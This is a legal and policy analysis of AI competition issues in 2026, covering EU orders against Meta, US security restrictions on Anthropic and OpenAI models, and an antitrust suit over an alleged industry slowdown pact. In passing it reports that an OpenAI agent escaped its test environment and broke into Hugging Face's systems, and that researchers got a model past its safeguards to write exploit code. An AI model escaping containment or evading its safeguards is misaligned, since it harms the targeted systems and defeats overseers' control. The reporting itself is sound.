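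In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to order a temporary return to the old terms. Meta readmitted its rivals in March but charged them a fee. The Commission objected to the fee in April, and in May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days.

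The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the order. Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. It had built the business service for other companies and had let AI developers use it, so shutting them out looked like an unlawful refusal of access. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the ban. Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors", as quoted in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). At an invented price of five cents a message, the developer of an assistant that sent a user 20 replies a day would owe Meta about €30 a month for that user, more than many people pay for a chatbot subscription.

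The Commission can impose such interim measures only if a company appears to have broken the rules and waiting would risk serious and irreparable harm. It had done so once before under the current procedure, against the chip company Broadcom in 2019. It acted this time because the market for assistants was growing quickly and a small developer might not survive until a final decision. If Meta disobeys, it could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover and daily penalties.

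Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. The objection is reasonable for OpenAI, which attracted hundreds of millions of users without relying on WhatsApp. It is weaker for the small firms that complained, because a start-up without a well-known app has few cheaper ways to reach people. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the full decision, published on 20 October, rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical strain justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access.

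Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order, but a judge can, as one did in 2001 with an interim order against the data company IMS Health. The order still appeared to be in force in early December. It ends when the Commission closes the case, or in June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has no deadline for a final decision.

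The outcome may depend on how much the Commission must prove about access. In *Bronner*, a 1998 case about newspaper deliveries, the Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm generally has to share its facilities only if rivals cannot do without them. The court relaxed this requirement in February 2025 for platforms that their owners had opened to others, in a case about Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its software for car screens. The Commission's description of WhatsApp as a service built for other companies seems designed to fit the easier test.

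The same test could help the customers of a licensed developer. A company that sells access to its models over the internet has built a service for others, so if it were dominant and cut off a competing software company, the Commission would not have to show that the competitor needed the model to survive. But the Android Auto judgment also lets a platform owner refuse access that would endanger the platform's security. A frontier developer could argue that it had to restrict its most dangerous models, and its case would be stronger if the government agreed.

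The WhatsApp order was also unusually simple to write. Meta had offered free access until October 2025, so the Commission could order it to restore its earlier terms without working out a fair price. A licensed developer that had never offered a model to outsiders would have no earlier terms to restore.

### AI and cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a list of duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, without the Commission having to prove an abuse first. The UK's strategic market status regime doesn't require proof of abuse either, but the CMA writes separate requirements for each firm, whereas the EU law sets out most of the duties itself.

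The act covers ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems, messaging, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not on the list. The act can still apply to AI inside a listed service, such as generated answers in Google's search engine, and a chatbot might count as a virtual assistant or a search engine. Selling other businesses access to a model does not clearly fit any of the ten.

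The Commission has used the act to help AI developers reach customers on phones. In July 2026 it adopted measures on how rival assistants can work with Google's Android. The law firm Hausfeld compares these measures with the WhatsApp order in *Reaching tipping point*. Hausfeld suggests that the Commission used its older powers against Meta because the case was urgent and the process under the act is more deliberative.

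The Digital Markets Act covers cloud computing, but by late 2025 no cloud service was subject to its duties. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. These figures suit an app store better than a cloud provider, whose customers are mostly businesses. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a service that misses the thresholds. In November 2025 it opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and a third into whether the act's duties suit cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025).

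On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate them. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) described their services as the two largest in the EU and an important gateway between businesses and customers. Amazon answered that the burden could damage Europe's competitiveness. Microsoft objected that the Commission had overlooked the growth of Google's cloud business and Gemini, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's objection has merit, since Google supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and would escape the new duties.

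The Commission planned to make the designations in November, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). It had not announced them by early December, but unnamed sources told Reuters that they were coming, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply.

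Designation would address one of the harms that the FTC's staff described. A gatekeeper may not use non-public data that its business customers generate on its service to compete with those customers. Amazon could not, for example, improve its own models by studying how Anthropic used its cloud. The rule would do less to restrict Amazon's use of information it received as an investor, because that information does not come from the cloud service. The act also limits obstacles to switching, and a separate law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching between cloud providers from 12 January 2027. Neither law clearly requires a cloud company to supply scarce chips to a developer.

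### Security and European champions in merger policy

The Commission's guidelines on mergers between competitors date from 2004 and do not count the creation of a large European company in a merger's favour. Merging firms can argue that a deal will cut costs or speed up innovation, but they must prove that customers will benefit and that they could not achieve the same result without merging. In February 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train businesses of Siemens and Alstom, although the German and French governments wanted a European champion that could compete with China's state-owned manufacturer.

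In May 2025 the Commission began to revise its merger guidelines. It asked how they should treat scale, innovation, investment, resilience, defence and security. AI companies could use these factors to defend mergers. A European developer such as Mistral, for example, could argue that it needed to merge to afford the computing power its American rivals buy, and that Europe should not depend on foreign models that another government can withdraw. The Commission planned to finish the revision in late 2026, and it is not yet clear how much weight it will give such arguments.

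New guidelines can change how the Commission applies the law, but the law would still require it to prohibit mergers that significantly impede effective competition. The Merger Regulation leaves public security mainly to member states. A government may use security grounds to block a deal that the Commission has cleared but, except perhaps for military products, not to allow one that the Commission has prohibited, even if the merging companies were the only two European developers with a licence.

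## US security restrictions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two steps that affected who could use new frontier models, but did not limit who could build them. It imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers. Selected US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned after almost three. The government also asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 only to a short list of approved partners.

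### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it is about protecting government computers and critical infrastructure from hackers, but Section 3 covers the release of new models. It requires officials to create a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order gives no figure for the threshold and does not mention other dangers, such as biological weapons.

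The order also directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners, who get the model early. The order doesn't specify how long their head start may last. Its only guidance on choosing partners is that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

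Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

For a developer, the main drawback of a review is delay. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model leads the market for 120 days before a rival overtakes it. Waiting 30 days would take up a quarter of that lead, unless the government tests the model while the developer is still running its own tests. A developer can formally decline the review and release its model at once, but the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that other companies feel pressure to follow.

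Ropes & Gray thought the list of trusted partners could create tiers of customers, with some companies getting the most capable models before others. A company left off the list could not use the order to demand the same access, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. But the list need not favour large companies, since another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

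### The unpublished review framework

Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with more than ten companies at the White House on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House also decided not to publish the framework, although the order did not classify it.

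Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public also did not know who the trusted partners were. Nor did the public know whether foreign governments could be among them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Stan reported that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

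Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the August briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it. If large customers began requiring reviewed models, those firms would lose sales.

The framework does not cover open models for now (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption helps competition because developers of open models can release them without waiting, while their closed rivals may have to wait up to 30 days. According to 高, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued that early restrictions on open models could leave the market to a few closed developers. The exemption is harder to defend on security grounds because an open model that proves dangerous cannot be withdrawn.

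### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

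On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. This one covered any access by a foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

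Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's technical staff began talks with the Commerce Department on 15 June. Three days later, a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said that his action raised important questions for the whole US AI industry.

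A second letter, on 26 June, let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies named in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the letter did not mention Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to its approved partners the same day. According to 高, government officials had to approve each customer.

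Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, having been on sale for about three of its first 22 days.

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power. Rivals that had received no such letter did not need to make these changes.

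Anthropic's tests suggested that the order had treated competitors unequally. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own older Opus 4.8 could all identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration code. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. The government could also answer that it was worried about what else the model might do if its safeguards failed more widely, a danger that weaker models did not pose.

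A published rule would have been fairer to competitors. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), pointed out that the Commerce Department could use an existing export category to set technical limits for all developers. Instead, it acted alone against one company. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

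Amazon's role is awkward because it invests in Anthropic, rents computing power to it and sells competing models. But Amazon also earned money from reselling Anthropic's models, and no public evidence shows that it reported the flaw to help its own models. Even a commercial motive would probably not have made Amazon liable, because petitioning the government is protected. The main exception is for a sham, in which a company uses the government process itself, rather than its result, to harm a rival.

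### The effect on Anthropic's customers

There appear to be no public figures on where customers went while the models were unavailable. Many probably stayed with Anthropic, since they could return to Opus 4.8 and few could have built much around Fable 5 in three days of use. OpenAI could offer GPT-5.5 to anyone who wanted to leave, but it could not sell its newest model freely either.

In the longer term, the restrictions may have made customers want a second supplier. A bank that lost access to a model overnight would have reason to keep another developer's model ready. That would help competition between the leading firms but do less for newcomers, because a cautious bank would probably choose another large developer. Customers abroad were in a weaker position. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

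Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the powers Congress had given the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's analysis supports part of that argument. The department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The withdrawal of the controls may have left the court with little to decide.

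### Bills to require review

Several members of Congress wanted to replace the voluntary system. On the day Trump signed the order, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 18 September he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA full access to the most powerful models before release, so the agency could check whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026).

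The duty to submit to review that Mills describes would not by itself let the NSA block a release. If the NSA could only inspect models, the bill would delay them without keeping any developer out of the market, though the delay would hurt newcomers the most.

Gottheimer also introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using Chinese open models on government systems. The bill would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors, but only in sales to the federal government.

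The Senate draft would go further and let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and it would override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions.

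The right to go to court would improve on the events of June, because a judge could ask why the government had blocked one company's model and allowed another's. But courts usually defer to the government on national security, and a lawsuit can last longer than a model stays competitive. The draft would also leave much discretion to whoever decided that a model was unsafe. If that were the commerce secretary, a political appointee whose department also promotes American exports would make the decision.

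Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law, although the government had just used a similar power against it. According to 高, OpenAI wanted a single national standard in place of state laws, while Google preferred to have an industry-backed body check voluntary safety audits under federal oversight.

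The Senate talks stalled in late September. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up a bill before the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, the committee's top Democrat released her own plan to address catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

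In July, House members introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment that month and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On 19 November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considered the number of Republicans notable because the White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

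None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next Congress would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

### Why antitrust law does not bind federal agencies

The Sherman Act applies to a "person", a term that includes companies but not the federal government. In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled on a case brought by Flamingo Industries, a maker of mail sacks, which accused the US Postal Service of suppressing competition and trying to create a monopoly in their production. Although the Postal Service ran much like a business and Congress had allowed people to sue it, the court ruled that it was part of the government and therefore not a person subject to antitrust law.

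Congress can apply antitrust law to federal agencies, as it did in 2006 for Postal Service products that compete with private ones, such as parcel delivery. It has passed no such law for the Commerce Department or the NSA. The FTC and the Justice Department can warn another agency that a restriction would harm competition, but they cannot overrule it.

Export decisions are unusually hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts normally review whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still argue that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech therefore had good reason to argue that the department had no power to issue the order. If the department did have that power, harm to competition would probably not be enough to overturn the order.

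Officials' approval does not extend the government's immunity to private companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices high. The companies argued that federal officials had known of the programme and encouraged it, but the court held that informal approval was no defence. A company that obeys a binding order is in a much stronger position, because it has no lawful alternative.

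| Measure | Who is kept out | Who chooses | Could US antitrust law reach the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | For a time, customers not chosen as trusted partners | Government and developer | Only the developer's part |
| Export order of 12 June | Foreign nationals, and in practice all customers | Commerce Department | No |
| Partial release of 26 June | Customers not on the list | Commerce Department | No |
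| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | For a time, customers without approval | OpenAI and government officials | Possibly OpenAI's part |
| American AI Security Act | Models awaiting review | NSA | No |
| Senate draft | Models judged unsafe | Government, subject to the courts | No |
| Project Glasswing | Customers Anthropic does not select | Anthropic, partly with the government | Anthropic's part |

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 is the hardest case in the table. OpenAI said it limited the launch at the government's request. If it could legally have refused, the decision was partly its own. But a customer that sued would still have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power or had made an unlawful agreement with another company.

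### Limits that developers set themselves

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its Mythos Preview model on general sale because the model was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In June, Glasswing partners were also the first to get Mythos 5.

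Antitrust law can apply to Project Glasswing because Anthropic set the limits itself, but a customer who sued for access would probably lose. In 1919 the Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose its customers, as long as it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. The customer would first have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, which would be difficult if the market included all frontier models, since OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic. The customer would have a better chance if the court limited the market to models that find software flaws, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model.

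The customer would then have to show that Anthropic had shut it out to weaken competition. Withholding a hacking tool from unknown customers would have an obvious security purpose. The case would be stronger if Anthropic supplied other security companies but refused one that was developing a competing model. Safety rules can also draw this suspicion outside court, as in June 2026, when Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised one of Anthropic's safety policies as anti-competitive.

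If Amazon, Google and Anthropic agreed to keep a rival cloud company out of Glasswing, the rival could sue under Section 1 of the Sherman Act without proving that any of them had a monopoly. No public evidence suggests such an agreement.

Government involvement has also made it harder to tell who decides which customers get access. By the end of June, Anthropic was working with officials to expand access to its partners in the United States and abroad. According to Semafor, the government had objected that an earlier release included partners too closely linked to China. If an official advised Anthropic to reject a customer but issued no order, the choice would legally be Anthropic's and antitrust law could apply to it, but the customer might never learn that the official was involved.

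Anthropic is also drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for judging the severity of techniques that get past a model's safeguards. It scores how much a technique helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hopes the standard will help form the basis of industry-wide rules. A common measure could have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. But it would also let established developers influence how customers and officials judge a newcomer's model.

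The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in 1988. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic pipe out of its model code, which many local governments adopted as law. The steel companies argued that antitrust law did not apply because they were trying to influence the government. The court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose members had economic interests. A developer harmed by a biased AI safety standard could use this precedent to seek damages for sales it lost because customers relied on the standard. It would have much more trouble recovering damages for sales it lost because the government had made the standard law.

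## The lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development

On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those products in a federal court in Northern California. They allege that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs want three times their losses, an injunction and a jury trial, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, appears to be the first US antitrust suit over cooperation on AI safety.

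### The public statements

The idea of a coordinated slowdown had been spreading since June. That month, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic's research institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

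In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman paused his company's training and told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.

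On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

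Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded favourably in public that day, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

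Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that this sequence is the core of the complaint. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. Eastman (2026) reports in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began to take shape months before September.

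### Evidence of an agreement

The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement, which courts describe as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. The agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, the complaint must also include facts that make an agreement plausible. Similar behaviour by competitors is not enough alone, because each may have made the same choice for its own reasons.

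The plaintiffs take all their facts from press reports and executives' public statements, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They call the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

The subscribers' best precedent may be a 1939 case about cinemas. The manager of a Texas chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, addressed to all eight, asking them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. The distributors largely went along, and the Supreme Court inferred an agreement without proof that they had spoken to one another. Amodei's essay was also an invitation, and every competitor knew the others had read it. But the distributors had changed their contracts by the time anyone sued, whereas the subscribers sued six days after the essay, when they could hardly show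 that any company had slowed down because of it.

The evidence is stronger against some of the four companies than others. Lehane's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but companies can work together for weeks on safety tests without promising to delay any releases. He did not name SpaceXAI, so the case against it rests mainly on Musk's public support for the essay. Altman's full reply is less damaging than a summary of it suggests. He wrote that OpenAI could begin "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption, and he was discussing safety requirements, not a limit on progress.

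The request for a waiver could help either side. A jury might infer from it that Amodei knew the plan was illegal, or that he had not yet agreed to anything, since a company that asks for permission usually waits for an answer before committing.

Internal documents could change this. A shared release calendar or a cap on the computing power used for training would be strong evidence of an agreement. So would a series of delays that made no commercial sense for any one company acting alone. Without such evidence, the plaintiffs must explain why Amodei wrote in November that "everything is happening faster".

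### Whether a slowdown would be unreasonable

If there was an agreement, the court must decide which legal standard applies. Some agreements, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them automatically. Courts judge most others case by case under the rule of reason. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and Felstead warns that a formal agreement to pause could be too, because competitors would be promising to stop developing and releasing products.

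The companies could answer that they had not limited output in the usual sense, because anyone could still buy as many subscriptions as before and the agreement affected only how fast the product improved. That argument might avoid the per se rule, but the agreement would still be harmful, because developers compete mainly by releasing better models.

In the closest precedent, the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association in 1969, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial, so no court ruled on the claim. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements held back a technology that protected the public, while Amodei wants to delay AI capabilities until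 protections catch up. But his plan would also have competitors decide together how fast a product should improve.

American courts generally save the per se rule for restraints they know well, and none appears to have ruled on an agreement to slow AI. So a judge would probably apply the rule of reason, at least if the slowdown depended on safety tests. The plaintiffs would have to show that the agreement harmed competition in a defined market. The companies could then argue that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiffs could reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

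The plaintiffs could argue that the four defendants make most of the leading models. The companies could point to Meta and the Chinese developers of open models, which have strong reasons to catch up if the leaders slow down. A pact lasting a few months might harm customers, but one lasting years would lose its effect as outsiders overtook its members. A licensing rule that excluded those outsiders would remove this limit on the pact's effect.

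### Safety as a defence

The main obstacle for the companies is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

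The court did not doubt that bad engineering kills people, but it held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Defendants therefore cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. They must show that the restraint makes the market work better. The court applied the same reasoning in 1986 to dentists who refused to send X-rays to insurers and claimed to be protecting patients. In 2021 it rejected an argument by American college sports authorities that their rules deserved special treatment because they served social goals.

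An agreement to slow AI because a race is too dangerous conflicts directly with this rule. The companies would do better to argue that safety is part of the quality customers pay for. A bank does not want a model that attacks other people's computers, and it cannot easily test for that itself, so a common test could help it choose. This argument works well for joint testing but less well for a slowdown, because the people a catastrophe would harm are mostly not customers. A court that looks only at the market for AI models may give no weight to protecting them.

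Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside the transaction. A 1993 case offers some support for flexibility. In it, a federal appeals court let a group of leading universities defend their joint limits on scholarships partly by pointing to the benefits for poorer students. But the universities were charities, whereas the AI companies would be limiting competition in their most valuable products. Felstead also points out that winning might take years. Meanwhile, a company would risk triple damages, follow-on class actions and suits by state attorneys general, which may be enough for its lawyers to advise against an agreement.

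European law is slightly more permissive. Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as it goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. An agreement among all the leading developers would probably find the last condition hardest to meet.

### Joint testing, standards and pauses

Researchers had noticed the conflict long before the lawsuit. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield looked for tensions between competition law and proposed forms of cooperation on responsible AI development. They suggested ways to reduce these tensions and thought companies should plan for them early. OpenAI's 2018 charter illustrated the difficulty by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level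 AI first.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* later proposed a more detailed scheme. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. Work would resume once the developers had dealt with the danger. The scheme has four versions, and the legal risk depends on which one companies choose.

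If each developer decides on its own to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. A collective promise to pause carries the most risk. Developers could instead each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. If the law requires the pause, antitrust is largely irrelevant.

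Felstead explains that a pause works only if companies commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors. These features would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement.

Joint standards are legally much safer. Competitors can usually develop a common test, share information about security flaws or agree on how to report incidents, because each remains free to decide what to sell and when. The risk grows if the companies exchange release dates or prices, require members to refuse to deal with developers that fail the test, or write the test so that only their own models pass. An open process with a neutral administrator makes such a biased test less likely. Smaller developers should also be able to take part and challenge results.

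Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1984, courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government face only single rather than triple damages. Four developers could use the act for a shared safety laboratory. They generally could not use it to limit what each member researches outside the venture, so it would not protect an agreement to pause development.

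### The subscribers' injury

Private plaintiffs must also show that the violation harmed their business or property, and that the harm came from reduced competition. The Supreme Court has accepted since 1979 that a consumer who pays too much for a product has suffered such an injury. The AI subscribers similarly claim that a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth less than they would otherwise be.

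The plaintiffs would need to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. In a hypothetical case, if a subscriber pays $20 a month and the slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable for six months, the loss is $6, or $18 after trebling. For ten million subscribers, the trebled total is $180 million. But nobody knows whether the missing improvement would have been 5% or nothing. Its value would also vary between subscribers, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes may not have noticed it, which makes it harder to treat all subscribers as one class.

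An injunction requires less proof, because the plaintiffs need to show only a threatened loss. A judge could then forbid the companies to coordinate but could hardly order them to train models faster, so each company could still slow down on its own.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the merits by early December. The companies had not commented when the Associated Press asked them the day after the filing. They can ask the judge to dismiss the case before the plaintiffs get access to internal documents, and their best argument looks to be that there is little evidence of an agreement.

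### The right to lobby for a licence

The plaintiffs say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This position avoids the Noerr–Pennington rule, which protects competitors that lobby the government together, even if they want to destroy a rival.

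The rule takes its name from two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railways had run a publicity campaign to persuade officials in Pennsylvania and elsewhere to restrict lorries, partly through groups that only looked independent. The court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to attempts to influence legislation, because applying it would deprive the government of information it needs and interfere with the right to petition.

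In *Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused large ones and the miners' union of persuading the secretary of labor to set a minimum wage for firms that sold coal to a federal power agency. The small company couldn't afford the wage. The court held that such lobbying was legal even if its purpose was to eliminate competition, and that the company could not recover damages for what the secretary had done.

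*Pennington* would apply almost directly to licences for frontier AI. Four developers could jointly ask Congress for a licence whose conditions only they could meet. If Congress agreed, a fifth developer could not sue them under antitrust law for having asked. A single company can do the same. In June, Amodei announced that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and intended to back it with substantial funds.

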